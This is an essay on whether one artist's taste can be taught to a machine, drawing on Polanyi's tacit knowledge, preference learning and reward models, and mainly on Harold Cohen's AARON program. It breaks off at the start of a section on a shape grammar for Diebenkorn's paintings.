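# Teaching a machine one person's taste: what artists' programs and expert systems show

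## What it means to give a machine someone's taste

Taste is a person's ability to tell better from worse in some kind of work, along with the preferences those judgments show. A painter uses it when immediately picking two prints out of ten without being able to say why. Since the 1970s artists have tried to build that ability into computer programs, first by writing rules and later by training models on their own ratings or finished works. Expert systems are programs that make decisions by applying a specialist's rules. Their builders faced the same problem, because the doctors and plant pathologists they worked with had good judgment but trouble explaining it. Developers of current AI models face it again when they train models on preferences that people hold firmly but find hard to explain.

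Harold Cohen, a British artist who began writing a drawing program called AARON around 1973, could start it at bedtime and find a hundred original images in the morning. In *Forty-Five Years Later…* (2007), he wrote that all of them were good and some were much better than good. He wanted the program to select which ones to print, but it could not.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the classic account of such judgments. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist, for example, can keep his balance without knowing how he does it, or while believing a wrong theory of how. Tacit knowledge, in this sense, is knowledge a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi also found it in how doctors diagnose illness, how taxonomists identify species and how people recognize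 familiar faces, and the painter's choice is another example.

Polanyi's explanation is about attention. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face as a whole and relies on the eyes and chin without attending to them. Once they focus on the chin, it no longer helps them recognise the friend. Similarly, repeating the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound drains it of meaning. If Polanyi is right, asking the painter "what is it about this one?" changes what she is looking at, and her answer may not describe what guided her choice. It is also hard to reconstruct a recognisable face from its parts. The British police of Polanyi's day kept a slide file of 550 facial features, from which a witness picked the closest eyes, lips and chin, but the resulting portrait was only ever one clue among others.

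Tacit knowledge may later be put into words, at least in part. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. But he argued that people had the skill before anyone studied it, and that a list of the acts leaves out the knack of coordinating them. He also saw a difficulty in teaching by example. A teacher who defines something by pointing at instances leaves a gap that the pupil has to bridge by his own effort. If he succeeds, he has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. A statistical model trained on a painter's choices has the same gap to bridge, and it may do so with a pattern that fits the examples but has little to do with what the painter saw.

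### Style, skill and taste

A machine might copy at least three things from an artist, and people who talk of "capturing" an artist often confuse them. Style is what the works look like, skill is how the artist makes them, and taste shows in which ones the artist keeps. A forger may have a painter's style and much of the skill without knowing which canvases the painter would have destroyed, while a good dealer may have the taste but be unable to draw. Cohen's program AARON had a recognisable style and, by his own account, coloured its images better than he ever had, but Cohen still chose which ones to print in the mornings.

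In practice, skill and taste are hard to separate. A colourist works bit by bit, adjusting what is already there, until he "somehow knows he has it right", as Cohen put it in *Driving the Creative Machine* (2010), a lecture at the Orcas Center. Each such judgement is a small act of taste, and colouring involves a great many of them. Cohen added that not even the greatest colourists could write down the instructions for a complex image and give them to someone else to carry out.

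Engineers divide the work between a generator, the part of a system that makes candidate works, and an evaluator, the part or person that judges which candidates are good. The digital artist Andy Lomas grows cell-like forms by simulation. His generator takes twelve numbers and develops a form from a single cell, often to more than a million cells. Lomas was the evaluator. He scored each form from 1 to 10, or 0 if it failed, and used the scores to guide the next small batch. McCormack and Lomas (2020), in *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning*, call evaluation a bottleneck in any evolutionary art system like this one. People tire, so the batches stay small, and artists who would like to hand over the judging find themselves "unable to formalise their aesthetic judgement in computable form".

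Taste can be built into either the generator or the evaluator. If all hundred of Cohen's overnight images were good, his rules must have excluded many bad ones, so some of his judgment was in the generator. The less judgment the generator contains, the more the evaluator must supply. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is worth keeping, and an automatic evaluator always accepts it but also accepts one in a hundred of the rest. That evaluator is right 99% of the time, but the artist still gets about ten bad candidates for every good one.

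### One person's taste and a group's

A painter choosing between prints may not choose what most people would, because taste in art varies greatly from person to person. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 faces for attractiveness, then separated the taste the raters shared from each rater's private taste. Private taste made up 40% of the total for faces and 75% for abstract art.

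Those percentages don't show how people disagree. People might agree on which end of a scale is better and differ only in how much they care about it. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested this on public datasets with about 20,000 raters and found that it described judgments of faces well enough, but not judgments of art. Among 553 people who had rated artworks, preferences ranged continuously from abstract to figurative, and 28% of the raters leaned the opposite way from the population average. Given 100 of a person's ratings, a model that allowed for such reversals predicted the person's other ratings with a correlation of 0.575, compared with 0.432 for a model of the population alone. But almost none of the 129 university students in Japan and China who rated 2,345 of the same artworks showed such a reversal, and two samples are too few to tell whether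 culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale made the difference.

A good model of what people like may therefore be a bad model of what one painter likes. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging people's preferences on politics, risk or privacy imposes somebody's values on the rest. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues write a preference as the sum of what a program can check, what words can state, what a group shares but cannot state, and a last term that combines noise and personal preference. This is sensible for studying editors, juries and voters, but much of what matters for a single artist may be in the last term, which they set aside.

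### Learning a preference from pairs

Preference learning means fitting a model to a person's ratings or choices so that it predicts new ones. Choices between two works are common raw material, partly because a mark of 7 given on Monday may not mean the same as a 7 given on Friday. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each work a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

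P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every work's score doesn't change the probabilities.

Fitting starts from the choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable. The painter kept two prints out of ten, which gives sixteen comparisons, because each kept print beats each of the eight rejected ones. These comparisons do not show which kept print is better or how the rejected prints rank among themselves. Suppose the current scores place a kept print one point below a rejected one. The formula then gives the painter's choice a probability of 27%, and the next step of the fit raises the kept print's score and lowers the rejected print's. If the kept print had instead been one point above the rejected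 one, the correction would have been a little over a third as large.

The formula assumes that one person's preferences fit on a single scale. It therefore cannot represent a painter who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen if each pairing brings out a different quality. Pooling choices from several people can also make firm, opposing preferences look like one mild preference. If 70 people in 100 always choose the figurative picture and 30 always choose the abstract one, the fitted scores differ by about 0.85, the same difference as for one person who wavers and picks the figurative picture seven times in ten.

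### How AI developers train on judgments

A reward model is a learned evaluator whose scores developers use to train another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers use these comparisons, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula, to train the reward model, a neural network that scores individual answers. They then adjust the language model over many rounds of trial and error so that it produces higher-scoring answers. The raters need not give reasons, so the reward model has to learn whatever in the text predicts their choices. That makes it the closest thing in ordinary AI training to a learned taste, though usually the pooled taste of many raters.

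A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a person or a model scores a work. The idea comes from educational measurement. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, define a rubric by criteria that are put into words, organised, distinct from one another and checkable one by one. They find rubrics attractive because a single score hides why an answer did well or badly. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each criterion has a weight, and the criteria an answer meets determine its reward. A rubric for short stories might give 5 points for a consistent narrator, 3 for an ending that grows out of the plot and 2 for keeping to the length. A story that meets only the first and last criteria gets 7 out of 10. If the rubric has just one criterion and a program can check it, such as whether a mathematical answer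 matches the known one, the method becomes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A constitution is a written statement of how a model should act and why. Developers may have a model use it to criticise and rewrite its own drafts, or to choose between two answers in place of human raters.

According to Spangher and colleagues, developers now improve models mainly through constitutions, rubrics and verifiers, which all rely on written standards. Developers can't write a standard for choices that nobody can explain, so they have to fit a model to the choices themselves.

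### Four views and a place to test them

Some people think taste can be written down, and that an artist with enough patience can turn it into rules. Others think a machine can learn it from examples, so that nobody needs to state anything. A third group thinks an interviewer can draw it out with questions. The interviewer may be an engineer or, as in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), a language model. A fourth group rejects all three views and thinks taste cannot be handed over. This position draws on the philosopher Frank Sibley's argument that no list of plain features settles an aesthetic judgment, and on the sociologist Harry Collins's account of knowledge that belongs to groups.

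Expert systems offer plenty of evidence here, but their failures can be blamed on the interview between engineer and expert. If a program based on a doctor's knowledge disappoints, the engineer may have asked the wrong questions, or the doctor may have been in a hurry. Artists' programs mostly rule out this explanation because the artist is both expert and programmer, so a failure to transfer a judgment is better evidence about the judgment itself. Cohen (1988), in *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden*, called AARON an "expert's system" rather than an expert system, partly because he had been both its programmer and its resident expert. He thought that keeping those two bodies of knowledge in separate heads was a fundamental limitation of the usual arrangement. He also judged the results, and by 2010 he could count forty years of a single programmer's work. Lomas, too, both developed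 his forms and rated them.

Successes are harder to interpret because these are single cases without controls, and the person who decides whether the program has learned his taste is the person who built it. Decades of daily work with a program may also change what an artist likes. Cohen described AARON as a means of expanding his own expert knowledge more than of packaging it for others, so what he was trying to capture was changing as he worked. Artists who take up programming may also have tastes that suit it. Cohen, for example, was already making paintings by rule for the 1966 Venice Biennale, two years before he first encountered a computer. The Computer Arts Society recounts that the computer artist Larry Cuba called AARON a "Harold Cohen simulator" and doubted that a model of one man's way of drawing applied to anybody else. Cohen readily agreed. A simulator of one man fits the aim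 of copying one man's taste, but it doesn't show how often the attempt would work with other painters.

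## Taste written as rules: Harold Cohen and AARON

AARON is probably the best evidence that an artist can write taste down. Harold Cohen worked on the program almost every day from the early 1970s until his death in April 2016, and for much of that time it made finished pictures without him. People often told him that computers can only do what someone tells them. Cohen was willing to grant this, but replied that the question then was what one is able to tell them. He also thought that most artists work by rule, and said in Studio 360's *Robopainter* (2015), a radio feature about the program, that "the vast majority of us follow rules that somebody else taught us."

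Cohen's reason for programming was close to the problem Polanyi described. In his 1979 paper *What is an Image?*, he called an artist an example of "an obviously-present, but virtually inaccessible body of knowledge". Making more art would not give him access to that knowledge, but writing a program might, because he would have to specify the steps before the program could do anything.

### Drawing by feedback

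Cohen began by asking what is the least a set of marks needs for people to see it as an image. His first answer was that viewers have to believe someone made the marks on purpose. He therefore wanted lines that looked hand-drawn, and he got them by programming AARON to imitate how a person steers a pen.

By 1979 the program had about three hundred rules. Each rule set out what to do when a particular combination of up to five or six conditions was met, and drawing a single line used twenty or thirty rules. Some fixed where the line should start and end, and its direction at each end. Others placed an imaginary signpost part of the way along. The pen veered towards the signpost, usually without reaching it, and once the pen had gone far enough the program set up the next one. Cohen compared this to turning off a main road into a narrow driveway, which a driver does by constantly correcting,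 without working out the whole curve beforehand. These corrections made the line look freehand, so Cohen never had to describe what makes a line lively.

Composition worked in a similar way. The program kept a map of what it had drawn so far and based its choices on it. If the rules for planning figures called for something inside a closed shape but the map showed too little room, the mapping rules overrode them. No part of the program held a plan of the finished drawing.

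Cohen tested AARON's drawings on museum visitors by having the program draw in public at Documenta 6 in Kassel and the Stedelijk Museum in Amsterdam, for almost five months in all and in front of nearly half a million people. Most visitors described landscapes with animals, fish and birds, although the program had no information about any of these. Some who knew Cohen's earlier paintings said they recognised his hand, although he had never consciously used the look of those paintings as a model. Rules about how to draw may therefore carry over something of the person who writes them, but the evidence is weak because Cohen gathered the reactions by talking to visitors himself and kept no formal records. Galleries provided a more demanding test by hanging framed drawings without explanation, and Cohen reported that nobody asked where they came from.

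### A hidden figure and a line around it

Cohen had expected to go on adding basic abilities to the program indefinitely, but by 1980 he had stopped finding new ones. He turned to the scribbles of young children. Eventually a child's round-and-round scribble drifts outwards and becomes a line that encloses the rest, and at about the same stage children begin to treat their marks as standing for things. Cohen (1994), in *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, admitted that all his attempts to simulate this failed. But he kept the scribble's structure, and from then on AARON first built a hidden "core figure", which could be as simple as a few joined sticks, and then traced a closed line around it.

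To trace the core figure, the program marked every cell of a grid that the figure passed through, then found a path around the marked cells, much as someone might feel their way around the walls of a maze. Cohen could set how far from the core the line should run and how often the program should correct it. A thigh got a line some distance out with few corrections, while a hand got a close line with many. These settings put a small part of Cohen's taste, his view that hands deserve more care than thighs, into numbers that a program can use.

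A colleague then asked whether AARON could draw an animal. Cohen had never drawn animals and had little idea what they looked like, so he gave the program a stick figure to enclose. The drawings startled him because they resembled the rock art of the African Bushmen. When he changed the hidden figure to allow for the bulk of the body but kept the same line-tracing method, the drawings looked more like the cave paintings of northern Europe. Cohen suggested that style in art may depend less on the artist's handwriting than on what the artist considers significant. If so, taste would be easier to write down, because people can often say what they think matters in a subject even when they can't describe how their hand moves.

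For composition, Cohen used the simplest rule he could think of, which was to put a thing wherever there is space for it. This worked until AARON began to draw people in gardens and the figures kept standing on each other's feet. Cohen then had the program keep a floor plan of the imaginary scene as well as a map of the page. A picture might include "some" trees, meaning any number from zero to four. Where the rules gave no reason to prefer one option, the program chose at random.

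AARON had no rules about harmony or balance, yet its drawings were satisfying, so Cohen questioned whether such principles have much to do with making art. That conclusion goes too far, because a rule that puts each new thing in an empty space will tend to spread things over the page, and a critic might call the result balanced. Cohen assumed that the rule added to the drawings' appeal. His fuller answer was that AARON's aesthetic came from so many interacting decisions that it made no sense to ask which one was responsible. He expected that anyone else who wrote a similar program would get a different aesthetic.

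Cohen's taste was in the code, in the sense that the code produced drawings he approved of, but he could not find it there. Visitors kept telling him that AARON had a personality. In the 1979 paper, Cohen said that he knew of nothing in the program to account for this personality and would not know how to change it. His son Paul Cohen, a computer scientist, quotes the passage in Right Click Save, an online magazine about digital art.

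### Which arm is in front

Until 1988 AARON drew people as flat cut-outs and could not draw an arm across a body. Cohen wanted such overlaps, so he gave the program a three-dimensional model of the body. He measured points on large medical illustrations of the skeleton and stored each one as three coordinates. The top level of the program only had to specify a posture, such as "seated", and lower levels worked out where the weight of the torso should fall.

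AARON drew the nearest things first and never erased, so it had to establish which parts of a body were in front of which. Standard graphics methods do this by comparing surfaces, but Cohen's figures had none, only points inside the body. He wrote rules instead. Cohen gave one as a deliberately simplified example, for a figure more or less facing the viewer. The left arm hides part of the torso, and the program must draw it first, if:

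- the left wrist is closer to the viewer than the left elbow;
- the left elbow is closer than the left shoulder;
- in the picture, the left wrist is to the right of the left shoulder;
- in the picture, the left wrist is no higher than the right shoulder.

The rule only makes sense if "left" means the viewer's left. Suppose the wrist, elbow and shoulder are 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0 metres away, so the arm is reaching forward. On the page, the shoulder is 40 units from the left edge and the wrist is 55, so the hand has come inwards across the chest. The wrist is 90 units up and the other shoulder is 140, so the hand is clear of the face. All four conditions hold. The program draws the arm and marks the cells inside its outline as taken. When it then draws the torso, it breaks off the outline at those cells, so a viewer sees an arm in front of a chest. If the wrist were only 30 units from the left edge,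 the hand would be out to the side of the body. The third condition would fail, and the program would need another rule to settle the order.

Anyone who has drawn from a model could check this rule line by line, because which part is in front is a matter of fact and a rule that gets it wrong produces a visible mistake. When Cohen left rules of this kind incomplete, it was often only because writing them took so much work. In 1991 he wanted the outlines of shoulders and noses to break off, as they do in most people's drawings, instead of closing on themselves. This required a slightly different core figure for each range of viewing angles. He wrote the ones for roughly frontal views but found the rest too tedious to write.

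A portrait was harder to specify. In 1992 Cohen tried to get AARON to produce a likeness of his friend Jerome Rothenberg, a poet, for the cover of a birthday book. He spent almost two months on the structure of heads, and the number of stored points grew from a few dozen to several hundred. Even then, he had to adjust the features by hand until he recognized his friend. He compared this to playing with a police identikit. After that, the program could turn the head or change the expression without losing the likeness.

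### Colour without a vocabulary

By 1986 Cohen thought it absurd that a program able to produce endless original drawings could not colour them. He had been a painter for decades, and colour had been central to his work. In *The Robotic Artist* (Cohen and Cohen, 1995), a conversation published for an exhibition in Boston, he said he "must obviously have known what some of those rules were" but found it frustratingly difficult to state them. When the program faced a problem, he usually asked himself how he would proceed, but with colour he could not describe what went on in his head.

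Cohen found that most colour theory deals with how to measure colours or how people perceive them, and that very little of it deals with how to use them. The exceptions, such as the work of the painter Josef Albers, were too closely tied to particular images. An apple green that works in one of Albers's squares will not have the same effect on a face. Ordinary language did not help much either. People have names for single colours and can say that one is lighter or more vivid than another, but they cannot discuss a whole colour scheme in detail. Cohen asked how anyone could write a program to manipulate material that he could not even describe in English.

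In 1992 Cohen found a way to approach colour, based on what he had been telling his painting students for years, that how light or dark a colour is matters more than its hue (its place on the spectrum). He argued that the eye mainly detects brightness, so a painter who controls the pattern of light and dark controls most of what a viewer responds to. He could not explain why he had taken so long to see the use of a fact he had worked with for half his life. He made quick progress once brightness was the main concern, and by the end of the year he judged AARON to be "a modestly able colorist".

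Cohen then devised what he called colour chords, ways of choosing several colours at set distances from each other in the space of all possible colours. Before that, the program had picked hues more or less at random and controlled their brightness. Every colour in a chord had to keep a required level of vividness as it became lighter or darker. Other rules concerned particular things. A face could never be green, while a sweater could be any colour, but a red sweater made a red background unlikely. By the summer of 1993 Cohen was basing his own oil paintings on AARON's colour schemes. He changed some schemes a little and others a good deal, though he said the changes didn't necessarily improve the colour.

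This strongly supports the view that taste can be written down. Cohen had concluded that people don't exactly think about colour, but he then solved much of the problem with something he already told his students. An expert who says he can't explain his judgment may already have explained it without noticing. But a maxim that a teacher gives every student isn't one person's taste, and good and bad painters alike can follow it. Cohen thought it worked for AARON partly because viewers look first at what an artist considers important, and an almost exclusive concern with brightness gave the pictures "a kind of simple authority".

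Cohen's later accounts give a different turning point. In the Orcas Center lecture of 2010, he put the breakthrough in the mid-1980s and connected it with a chess computer's victory over Garry Kasparov, although that happened in 1997. In this version, he realised that people and machines have different resources. A human colourist sees well but cannot hold a complex colour scheme in the mind, so he adjusts the picture bit by bit. AARON could not see at all but could store a scheme of any complexity, so it could plan all the colours in advance. The two accounts are compatible, since the earlier one explains what the rules should control and the later one why rules could stand in for sight. The 1994 text is the safer guide to the chronology, because Cohen wrote it within two years of the events.

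The colour rules also depended on the medium. Cohen developed them on a screen, which mixes coloured light, and then built a painting machine that used fifteen fabric dyes. Only about half of AARON's screen colours had a dye equivalent, and a dye that was vivid green in the pot could dry to a dull green with yellow edges. Cohen gave up on translating the colours and started building a new version based on the dyes. A human painter who changes materials also has to learn how they behave, but can see when a colour has gone wrong and mix another.

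### The half-hour algorithm

The colour rules became a long list of situations, each with an instruction. Colour relationships are hard to sort into situations, and the list kept growing. A change in one place often broke something elsewhere, a problem that builders of expert systems knew well. In 2006 Cohen began to rewrite all the rules to describe colours by hue, lightness and saturation (how strong or greyish a colour is) instead of by amounts of red, green and blue. Before he had finished, he woke up one morning with a much simpler plan, which seemed too crude to work. Franz Inc.'s *Exploring the Code of Creativity*, a profile by the company that supplied his programming language, reports that he had breakfast and then wrote the code in twenty minutes, though Cohen usually said half an hour.

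The fullest description comes from Cohen (2009), in *The Art of Self-Assembly*, a talk at a seminar on computational creativity. For each image the program does the following:

1. It picks nine numbers at random, three from a high range, three from a middle range and three from a low range. (The original version had seven in each.) These nine are the only values that lightness and saturation can take anywhere in the image.
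2. It writes a "script" of two-letter codes. The first letter gives the range for lightness and the second the range for saturation, so HL means a light colour with little saturation. There are nine possible codes.
3. It gives each code in the script a percentage, which determines how often the program will use that code when it makes a new colour.

In Cohen's example, the script uses HM 70% of the time, ML 20% and HH 10%. Suppose the high numbers are 80, 85 and 92, the middle ones 45, 52 and 60, and the low ones 10, 18 and 25, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a new colour, the program might select the code HM and pick 85 for lightness and 52 for saturation. Over many colours, lightness would average about 79 and saturation about 49. Most of the picture would be pale and moderately saturated, with some greyish middle tones and a few areas that are both light and vivid.

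AARON set hue separately. In the first versions, which still showed recognisable plants, all the leaves on a tree had the same hue and differed only in lightness and saturation. Later versions set hues more by how they related to the background and to each other, but Cohen does not give the procedure in his talk.

The first results astonished Cohen. In the Orcas Center lecture, he said the images were as good as those made with the old rules and much more varied. He was the only judge, and he described no blind comparison between the two systems. But he had spent years on the old rules and had no obvious motive to prefer a replacement that took half an hour. He also kept using the new method. Computer Arts Society's *Harold Cohen AARON, Colorist* (2012), an archived notice for a talk he gave in November 2006, describes the method as already in its third version, with "twenty years of accumulated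 expertise" collapsed into a few lines of code.

### Where the simplicity came from

The notice's wording suggests that the old rules had contained a simple principle, and that in 2006 Cohen finally wrote it on its own. Much in the algorithm fits this. It controls lightness and saturation tightly and hue more loosely, which is the advice he gave his students and the idea that had enabled AARON to colour in 1992. The requirement that colours in a chord stay vivid as they get lighter or darker was already a rule about how lightness and saturation go together. Limiting an image to nine values also means that the same values recur across the picture, which would help the colours look related. Cohen argued that the algorithm either worked by a very unlikely accident or was "profoundly knowledge-based", and he doubted that anyone without long experience of both colour and programming could have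 invented it.

On the other reading, the program had ended up with a way of colouring that was foreign to Cohen. In three years of use, he never managed to read a script and predict what it would produce, as a musician might read a score and hear the tune. He could not write a script to get an effect he wanted, and he could change an existing one only in the most general way. One script produced delicate silvery greys unlike anything he might have done as a painter, and another produced an almost completely black image. He had to reread his own code before he could describe it. He thought no human colourist could work like this. If the algorithm had been a summary of his rules, he should have been able to use it to get what he wanted, and its colours should have looked more like the old ones.

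Both readings leave out Cohen's own selection of scripts, which he mentions almost in passing. When the program chose its scripts at random, it produced a wide range of colour schemes. Most were perfectly usable, but very few were of any use to him. So he stopped the program from writing a new script for every image and kept a handful that reliably gave vivid results he found interesting. The algorithm alone seems to have captured a general competence at telling which colours work together. Cohen applied his own taste by looking at what the scripts produced and discarding most of them.

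That explains why the code could be so short and why Cohen could not predict the results by reading it. He didn't need to know what good scripts had in common, because he only had to recognise good pictures when a script produced them. As with Lomas's cell forms, he wrote a loose generator and then evaluated its output, though he judged whole scripts where Lomas scored single forms. Cohen's accounts of the algorithm don't describe a blind test in which he and other people rated images from his chosen scripts and from random ones. Such a test would have shown how much of the quality came from his choice.

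The same thing happened with shapes. In 2009 Cohen replaced his hand-written procedures for drawing plant-like forms with small cells that attached themselves to each other by local rules. The program then drew a line around the cluster. If each cell joined only the most recent one, the cluster grew into a tendril. If growth occasionally went back to an earlier cell, the cluster branched like a plant. When Cohen tried to design rules for an octopus or a fish, the results were "uniformly hopeless". He got usable forms only when he ignored what the outcome would look like. He said at the Orcas Center that he then either liked what emerged and used it, or didn't like it and abandoned it.

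### An "expert's system"

Cohen called AARON an "expert's system", a phrase that makes most sense given this long habit of writing, looking and revising. He was the expert, and he used the program to see what his own ideas led to. He wrote that his understanding of art would not have developed as it did if he had not seen the program carry it out, and that the program could not have improved without that developing understanding. He could be surprised by his own beliefs. In Cohen and Cohen, he said of such moments, "I didn't realize that that is what I believe."

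A conventional team would have found Cohen's 2006 colour algorithm hard to reproduce. Cohen had spent two years at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, where he saw impressive systems that engineers had built from other people's expertise. He came to suspect their success depended on how far the expert's way of working was from the programmer's, and mixing colours is very unlike writing code. An engineer who interviewed a painter about colour would at best have got a list of rules. The algorithm does not resemble anything a painter does, so no painter would have described it, and an engineer would have had no reason to try it. Cohen, who had spent half a lifetime in each trade, did try it and knew within half an hour that it was worth keeping.

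AARON gives qualified support to the view that taste can be written down. Cohen got the program to produce pictures that met his standards, night after night, with no help while it ran. He did this by looking at what each version produced and keeping the changes that improved the pictures, rather than by working out his standards first. The code is the result of several decades of such judgments. This suggests that an artist is more likely to succeed by writing a rough version and correcting it for years than by trying to write out all the rules at the start.

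It is also uncertain whose taste the program reflected. Cohen insisted in 1995 that he had never tried to simulate his own work. At first he wanted AARON's pictures to be indistinguishable from those of human artists. Later he preferred them to look as if an intelligence from an unfamiliar culture had made them, as African sculpture looked to European artists in the late nineteenth century. He wanted pictures that he would admire, including ones he would never have painted. A program can meet that aim by departing from its author's habits, so the silvery greys count as a success by his taste, even though they were unlike his own work.

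### Which ones to print

AARON's program never included a way to choose between finished pictures. In 1979 Cohen wrote that it could produce thousands of pretty good drawings but had "no critical judgment" to tell which were better. He saw no obvious way to program a critic, because art has no built-in goal like winning in chess, by which a move can be judged good or bad. AARON also began each drawing as if it had never made one before.

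By 2006 Cohen wanted a critic for the hundred images that were waiting each morning. In a paper that year, quoted in Right Click Save, he wrote that he could look at the pictures, but AARON had only the numbers behind them. The program could record the settings for every picture, but the settings did not describe what the picture looked like. Cohen would have had to invent a way of describing images that matched what he saw and put it into a form the program could use. He would then have had to work out which combinations of settings went with the images he liked, and he wondered whether all this was possible.

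His son, Paul Cohen, thinks part of this obstacle has since gone. Neural networks can learn their own descriptions of images, so nobody has to design those descriptions by hand, and reinforcement learning offers a way to trace a good or bad result back to the many choices that led to it. He expects that art-making programs can now learn to do better, given enough data. That leaves open what "better" should mean, a question his father framed as a difference between a program's rules and the criteria behind them.

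Most of what is known about how Cohen chose among AARON's images comes from one long answer he gave the psychologist Louise Sundararajan in April 2013. *Mind, Machine, and Creativity* (Sundararajan, 2013) prints it in full. He pictured AARON's output as a bell curve, with most images in the middle, roughly where he expected, and a few at the edges that showed things he had not anticipated. He tended to pick outliers that pointed the way he wanted to go next. At other times he picked an image because it was an outstandingly clear example of what he thought he was doing, or because it was exactly the reverse. Often he gave no reason. "I don't bother to articulate why I prefer one image to another," he wrote, any more than he would for two paintings by Cézanne.

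"Don't bother" is weaker than "can't", and Cohen might have given reasons if someone had pressed him. The reasons he did give are a bigger problem for a written rule. He could choose a typical image or a highly untypical one, depending on what he needed. The untypical images he valued were unlike most of what he had seen from the program, so a list of features he had liked before would tend to miss them. His standard also changed as his work did. By 2013 he was choosing drawings to paint from, in a new manner, and he said he was still unsure what to look for. He wrote that selection, once a critical judgment after the event, had become "part of the creative process".

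AARON could not judge its own images, so its reputation also depends partly on Cohen's selection. Cohen said in 2009 that he would hang a dozen of the hundreds of images the program had made, and that most gallery visitors then concluded that the creativity was his. They were partly right, since he had chosen the dozen. A version he delivered to the Carnegie Science Center in Pittsburgh that May gave a fairer view of the program alone, because nobody selected its images. It ran on a large screen and replaced much of its image about every five minutes, or roughly a hundred thousand images a year, which the centre did not store.

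### Colouring by hand again

With the new form generator of 2009, AARON could finally handle colour, form and composition without Cohen. He had worked towards this autonomy for decades, and he was miserable. In 2010 he took out oil paints that had been in storage for ten years and began to paint over the program's prints. Within months he was reworking all of them, and from then on AARON supplied what he called underpaintings, which he finished by hand.

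Sundararajan's *Harold Cohen (1928-2016)* gives several of Cohen's explanations for this. In one, he had lost his dialogue with the program and needed to restore it. He told an interviewer that it was almost like facing a divorce. In another, after failing to win a public commission, he grew increasingly irritated by the neutral backgrounds of some small panels he had printed for it and decided to get rid of them. In a third, he had been simplifying AARON's images, and the larger, flatter shapes made it obvious that no hand had touched them. He argued that viewers look for meaning in an image only if they believe someone intended it, and that brushwork encourages that belief.

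None of these accounts describes AARON's colour as poor. Cohen still rated it above his own in 2007, and he later said that by early 2009 he had nothing left to contribute to it. But within three years of that praise he was painting over the results. According to Sundararajan, he had expected a layer of real paint to be enough, but he worked mostly on small shifts of emphasis that changed how the image read, and added no forms of his own. The most likely explanation is that he now wanted something different. The algorithm still met the standards he had held in 2006 and could not adjust when they changed.

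In 2015 Cohen stopped using paint but continued to colour AARON's drawings himself. *Fingerpainting for the 21st Century* (Cohen, 2016), a short note dated eleven weeks before he died, describes a seven-foot touch screen on which he coloured selected AARON drawings with his finger. The computer stored each colour he mixed in a numbered "pot", and changing its contents changed that colour everywhere in the picture. He found that this made him think more about the relationships between colours than he had before. The printer could not reproduce some of the screen colours on canvas, so he adjusted the others by hand until the relationships looked right to him.

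## Other programs that write down an artist's style

AARON shows that an artist can turn a good deal of judgment into rules, but few artists could or would spend forty years on one program. By the 1980s several people were trying something similar. Architects and computer scientists wrote rules for the work of a famous architect and a famous painter. The composer David Cope wrote a program that took its patterns from scores, and the composer George Lewis wrote a program that improvises as a virtual orchestra. All of them produced recognisable work, but they were much less successful at capturing the judgment that separates a good work from an acceptable one.

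### Houses that grow from a fireplace

A shape grammar is a set of rules for replacing one shape with another. George Stiny and James Gips devised the method in the early 1970s, modeling it on the grammars that linguists write for sentences. The user starts with a simple shape, finds a part of it that matches the left-hand side of a rule, replaces that part with the shape on the right-hand side, and repeats until the design is complete. Different choices lead to different designs, so a short list of rules can define a large family of them.

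*The Language of the Prairie* (Koning and Eizenberg, 1981) gives a grammar for Frank Lloyd Wright's prairie houses, the long, low houses he designed in the American Midwest around 1900. The grammar is based on eleven examples. Its rules start with the fireplace and add blocks around it, each with its own function. Blocks can run into one another, and the rules can apply again to their own output, so the plan spreads outwards from the fireplace. Further rules turn this basic composition into a detailed house.

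Wright was a hard case for a shape grammar. Terry Knight, an architecture professor who writes shape grammars herself, recalled in 1996 that people used to name him as an architect whose work was too organic for any grammar. He had also died in 1959, so nobody could ask him which of the new designs he would have built. Julie Eizenberg later described writing a grammar as a balance between allowing everything she wanted and allowing nothing she didn't. Excluding the unwanted designs takes taste, and here she and Hank Koning relied on their own taste to judge what looks like Wright.

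Critics have mostly objected to what the grammar leaves out. *A Combined Plan Graph and Massing Grammar Approach* (Lee, Ostwald and Gu, 2017) notes that several researchers have argued that the social and functional properties of Wright's houses matter more than their forms. In *Formalizing Abstract Characteristics of Style*, Koile tried to include some of these properties with a design program that links qualities such as privacy and shelter to physical details, and reported successful experiments on the prairie houses. This program is closer to an evaluator because a designer can use it to check a plan against a stated aim, though someone still has to name the qualities that count.

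A grammar also doesn't specify which permitted step to take next. The architectural theorist Richard Coyne thought this was a serious omission, because that choice is where a designer interprets and judges. One of Coyne's students worked through a similar grammar for the villas of the Renaissance architect Andrea Palladio and found sequences of steps in which the plan's grid grew without limit. Every step followed the rules, but Palladio probably wouldn't have wanted the result.

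### Diebenkorn's lines

Unlike Wright, Richard Diebenkorn was alive to comment on the grammar of his paintings. He painted his *Ocean Park* series, large abstract canvases divided by straight lines, in Santa Monica from 1967. Joan Kirsch, an art historian, studied the paintings mostly in reproduction and wrote the rules, and her husband Russell Kirsch, a computer scientist, programmed them. They published the grammar in *The Anatomy of Painting Style* (Kirsch and Kirsch, 1988).

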